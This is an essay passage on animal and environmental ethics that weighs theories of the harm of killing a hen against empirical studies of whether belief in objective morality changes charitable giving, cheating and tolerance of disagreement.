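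Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, rejects what she calls the "Surprising Claim", that people have strong reasons not to cause animals pain but no strong reasons not to kill them in the prime of life. She also rejects McMahan's account, which she treats as one way of supporting the claim. McMahan himself doubts that suffering matters much more than death for animals. People put their pets through painful treatment to save their lives, which makes sense only if the good years afterwards count for a lot. Lamey (2019), in *A View to a Kill*, uses time-relative interests to argue that killing can harm even animals that have no desires about the future and no conception of themselves as existing over time.

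The discount faces a difficulty with future pain. Suppose the farmer did something now that would cause the hen great pain in four years. The hen's weak connection to its later self would not make that pain any milder. McMahan can reply that the hen will then have a full-strength interest in avoiding the pain, whereas a hen that dies now will have no later interests. That distinguishes the cases, but it means that the hen's later interests count fully only if somebody lets it live long enough to have them.

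### Whose attitudes, and when

Some of these disagreements are about what is good for a hen, and realists can take either side. One realist may think it objectively true that only getting what one wants is good for anyone. If the hen wants nothing beyond the next mouthful, this realist will think it loses almost nothing. Another realist may think pleasure is good for the hen whether or not the hen wants it in advance, and so count all 40 units as a loss. Realists who count the loss this way can still disagree about whether the second hen makes up for it.

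Subjectivists divide in a similar way. If only the hen's present attitudes confer value, its next four years have little or none. A subjectivist who counts the attitudes the hen would have later can say that it loses four years of things it would have valued, such as the meals it would have enjoyed. Another might look to human attitudes instead, and ask whether people would oppose the killing if they vividly imagined the life it cut short.

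Other disagreements are metaethical. One is whether the hen's loss gives a reason to a farmer who doesn't care about it, which is the same dispute as the one about suffering. Another is whether anything can be valuable without being good for someone. If nothing can, the unconscious patient's life has no value beyond what it does for others, and the utilitarian's total needs further defence.

Both kinds of disagreement leave open what hens are like. If biologists showed that hens remember last month and plan for next week, Tooley's argument would no longer clearly exclude them, and McMahan would have to discount their future less. A utilitarian who counted only pleasure would still accept the replacement.

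## Whether belief in objective value changes behaviour

Philosophers with opposed theories of value can agree that people should not cage hens, but ordinary people might still treat animals differently depending on which theory they believe. Advocates for animals and wild nature often hope to persuade the public that both have objective value. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin discuss an argument along these lines from the philosopher Darren Domsky. Suppose a woman thinks that forests matter only because of human attitudes. She knows that biology and upbringing shaped her attitudes and could have shaped them differently, so she may find the duty to protect a forest easy to dismiss when it becomes inconvenient. A realist, who thinks the duty binds her whatever her preferences, may be more likely to act on it.

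The woman can reject realism and still take her duties seriously. Blackburn points out that it is itself a moral question whether she should care less about forests once she knows where her attitudes came from, and she can answer that she should not. An argument going back to Hume even gives expressivists the advantage. They hold that anyone who judges that she ought to free a hen is already somewhat motivated to free it, whereas many realists think a person could make that judgement and feel no inclination to act. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin put little weight on either argument, because how people behave is an empirical question.

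### Giving to charity

Young and Durwin (2012) tested this question in *Moral realism as moral motivation*. Durwin canvassed near Boston subway stations for a charity that helps poor children, and 138 passers-by stopped to talk. He asked some whether they agreed that "some things are just morally right or wrong", wherever a person is from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that "there are no absolute right answers to any moral questions". A control group heard neither question. He then described the charity and asked everyone for a donation.

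In a second experiment, 200 people took part online for 11 cents each. They said how much they would consider giving to a charity of their choice, up to $20, but gave no money. The relativist-sounding question was milder this time and ended with the idea that people must discover their own moral truths. The control group answered a question about whether online studies are useful. Young and Durwin left out nine people who disagreed with their question or did not finish.

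| Question | Agreed to donate on the street | Average gift named online | Named any gift online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist-sounding | 23 of 46 | $9.86 | 59 of 74 |
| Relativist-sounding | 11 of 45 | $7.32 | 52 of 58 |
| Control | 11 of 47 | $6.17 | 53 of 59 |

Young and Durwin report that the realist-sounding question doubled the rate of giving on the street. The numbers of donors in the table are inferred from their test statistics. Online, the same question did not make people more likely to offer money. The average offer rose because those who did offer money tended to offer more, and more of them offered the full $20.

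The doubling on the street comes from only a dozen extra donors. Durwin also knew which question each person had heard and what he hoped to find, so he may have been more persuasive with some people without realising it. Young and Durwin say that canvassers who did not know the hypothesis found the same basic pattern, which partly addresses this worry.

All but one of the passers-by agreed with whichever question Durwin asked them. Many would probably have agreed with both, so he did not convert anyone to realism. At most, he brought one thought to mind just before asking for money. This is poor evidence of how someone behaves after years of believing in objective value.

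Young and Durwin suggest two reasons why thinking of moral rules as real might make people more generous. It may make them more eager to avoid punishment or shame, or to see themselves as good. It may also make them feel closer to strangers, if they think the same rules apply to everyone. If the second explanation is right, people might not become more generous towards hens, which have no moral rules.

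The charity was also one that nearly everyone approves of, and Young and Durwin warn that controversial causes might give different results. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin similarly point out that strengthening the resolve of someone convinced that environmental regulations are a serious injustice would be bad for the environment. Greater confidence in objective morality could also make a farmer less willing to open the cage, if he believes it is objectively true that animals exist for human use.

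### Cheating

O'Boyle (2018), in *Moral Relativism, Religion, Darwinism, and Unethical Behavior*, describes an experiment from Rai and Holyoak's *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior* (2013). Some participants read a relativist argument in favour of a controversial cultural practice, and others encountered the view that morality is absolute. Those who read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat in a dice game.

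O'Boyle, then an undergraduate at Ohio State University, used another of Rai and Holyoak's measures in an online study of 250 people. Participants first read a short passage about God, evolution or the definition of a planet. They then imagined finding a four-dollar item labelled four cents in a grocery shop, and said how likely they would be to pay the lower price. The passages made no significant difference to people's relativism or to their willingness to pay four cents. Because the passages didn't change people's relativism, the study is a weak test of whether relativism encourages cheating.

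Neither original finding has a replication listed in FORRT's large online atlas of replications, on its page for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. The page covers 58 studies from the journal, which published both papers, but includes neither of them. Other researchers have tried to repeat 38 of the listed studies, and 21 of those have at least one failed attempt. One of the failed attempts tested a 2013 claim that people who disbelieve in free will conform more.

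Researchers have also failed to confirm similar claims about cheating. Young and Durwin cited an experiment in which people cheated less after being reminded of the Ten Commandments. *Do Moral Reminders Reduce Cheating?* (Verschuere, 2018) reported 25 attempts to repeat that experiment, with 5,786 participants, and the reminder had no observable effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*. Two psychologists reported in 2008 that people cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion, but Nadelhoffer and colleagues could not confirm this in five studies with about 2,500 people (Bownds, 2020, *Reconsidering the value of believing in free will*).

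These failures are a reason to doubt that a sentence or two of philosophy can reliably change how people behave. They do not show that Young and Durwin or Rai and Holyoak were wrong, because those studies tested different ideas.

None of these experiments measured how people treat animals, though some online participants may have had an animal charity in mind, since they could choose any charity. In *Perceiving Nonhumans*, Kasperbauer (2014) complains that animal ethicists often make claims about human psychology without citing evidence. Regan, for example, assumed that people could use reason to overcome their partiality towards those close to them. Kasperbauer argues that people decide whether an animal counts morally mainly by whether they think it has feelings such as pain, and that they recognise these most readily in animals that look and act like humans. If he is right, an advocate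 might do more for the hen by showing people that it is in pain than by persuading them that its pain is objectively bad.

### Universal rules and objective ones

Schwenkenbecher and Rubin argue that Young and Durwin tested the wrong contrast. Asking whether some things are right or wrong wherever a person comes from tests for belief in universalism, the view that the same moral standards apply to everyone. The question is not about whether those standards are independent of what anyone thinks. An expressivist can answer yes, and so can a constructivist whose considered norms forbid hurting hens everywhere. If answering yes makes people more generous, it can do so for people who reject realism too.

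Only the relativist-sounding question clearly expressed a view that conflicts with realism, and people who heard it gave about as often as those who heard no question. This counts against Domsky's suggestion that people take their duties less seriously once they think of morality as a product of culture. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin conclude that environmentalists should perhaps worry about relativism, citing Rai and Holyoak in support, but not about the rejection of realism as such.

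They also argue that belief in realism could make it harder for people to change their minds. This matters to anyone who thinks common moral views are mistaken. Many environmental ethicists, for example, want people to accept responsibility for harms that no individual causes alone, such as climate change. Opponents of cages also want many people to think differently about what they buy.

The psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people how far they thought various moral statements had a correct answer. They also told participants that someone else disagreed with them, and asked whether that person must be mistaken. The more objective people thought a moral belief was, the less likely they thought they were to give it up. They were also more uncomfortable with anyone who disagreed about such a belief, and more inclined to think that person immoral.

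This is only a correlation. People may call a belief objective because they are already sure of it. If so, persuading them to reject realism would not make them more open-minded. Goodwin and Darley also asked people to predict whether they would change their minds, but did not observe whether they did.

Schwenkenbecher and Rubin accept that these questions, too, don't distinguish realists from constructivists. But they argue that most people have never heard of sophisticated alternatives to realism, so those who give objective-sounding answers are probably realists about the issue. The same reasoning would make Young and Durwin's experiment better evidence about realism than Schwenkenbecher and Rubin allow. They can't easily dismiss the evidence that realism makes people more generous while relying on similar evidence that it makes them stubborn.

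They add that people who reject realism have a further motive to seek agreement. Many constructivists and expressivists think the purpose of moral discussion is to help people cooperate, so ignoring people who disagree would defeat the purpose. A realist who is sure of her view has no such reason to compromise. But a realist who thinks that one side must be wrong has a reason to keep arguing until they find out which. And if people discuss morality in order to cooperate, they could reach a satisfactory agreement that leaves out hens, which can't take part in the discussion.

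### What ordinary people believe

*Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) describes studies showing that the same person may treat some moral questions as objective and others as relative, although philosophers have often assumed that most people think of morality as objective. In a 2008 study by Goodwin and Darley, 83 per cent of people gave objectivist answers about robbery but only 17 per cent did so about euthanasia. People are more likely to call a moral claim objective when they think that most others agree with it. If this holds for claims about animals, people may be more likely to treat it as an objective fact that torturing a dog is wrong than that eating a hen is wrong.

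Moss and colleagues add that recent studies have tended to find more relativist answers than objectivist ones. They cite Pölzler and Wright's *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019), which introduced a new way of measuring these views. Pölzler and Wright explain that many philosophers see some reason to believe morality is objective if ordinary people experience it as objective. If people don't generally experience it that way, realists lose this argument, although realism could still be true.

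However, people may not understand the questions. Bush and Moss point out in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* that even trained professionals struggle with these concepts. In one study by Moss and colleagues, participants read statements in which a survey respondent said outright that their view of morality applied to every moral issue, and 42 per cent misread at least one as applying only to some issues.

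Even a replicated result may be hard to interpret. In 2011 Sarkissian and colleagues found that people gave more relativist answers about disagreements with a remote warrior tribe, or with aliens who cared only about making pentagons, than about disagreements within their own culture. FORRT's entry on *Folk Moral Relativism* records a successful replication. But Moss and colleagues discuss later work suggesting that participants thought the outsiders had failed to understand the act in question, so those participants may not have been relativists.

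Moss and colleagues propose that when people call a moral question objective or relative, they are partly signalling how much disagreement they will tolerate. In one experiment, 440 people judged imaginary survey respondents who took an objectivist or relativist view of particular moral issues. Participants rated the moral character of objectivists higher than that of relativists when the respondent shared their moral opinion, and lower when the respondent disagreed with them. In both cases, they rated objectivists as more committed to their values.

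An advocate who insists that caging hens is objectively wrong may therefore impress people who already agree and put off the people she needs to persuade. This is a guess, since Moss and colleagues measured what people thought of the speaker, not whether they changed their minds.

### Species for their own sake

Writing in October 2026 for the Rewilding Institute, a conservation group, McFarland praises its commitment to speak up for wildlife and land "for their own sake". But she notes that the phrase leaves open whether their value depends on people, since those who defend art for art's sake don't mean that paintings would have value if nobody valued them. She thinks conservationists must defend the intrinsic value of species, ecosystems and evolution "even if it is only subjective". Young and Durwin's experiments give her little reason to fear that admitting this value is subjective would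 make people less willing to help.

In *Anthropocentric Ethics vs. Biocentric Ethics*, Kirk Robinson (2026) argues that wildlife management ultimately depends on values, even when managers call it science-based. Scientists can help hunters kill game every year without exhausting the population, but they can't determine whether wild animals should be a resource for hunters. Robinson favours a biocentric ethic, which holds that wild animals have value apart from human interests and that this affects how people may treat them.

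Robinson builds on the land ethic of the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they help keep the community of soils, waters, plants and animals whole, stable and beautiful. Leopold also wanted people to respect the other members of that community. Robinson points out that someone might respect an animal only for its role in the community, and that this kind of respect would not give the animal moral standing. He therefore sets out to extend the land ethic into a biocentric one.

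McFarland and Robinson need not disagree about where value comes from. A subjectivist who values wolves for their own sake can say that wolves matter apart from any use people have for them. In practice, it probably matters more whether people value individual animals or only species than whether they think that value is objective. A hunting quota that keeps a species abundant might satisfy someone who cares only about species, but it does nothing for the animals that hunters shoot.
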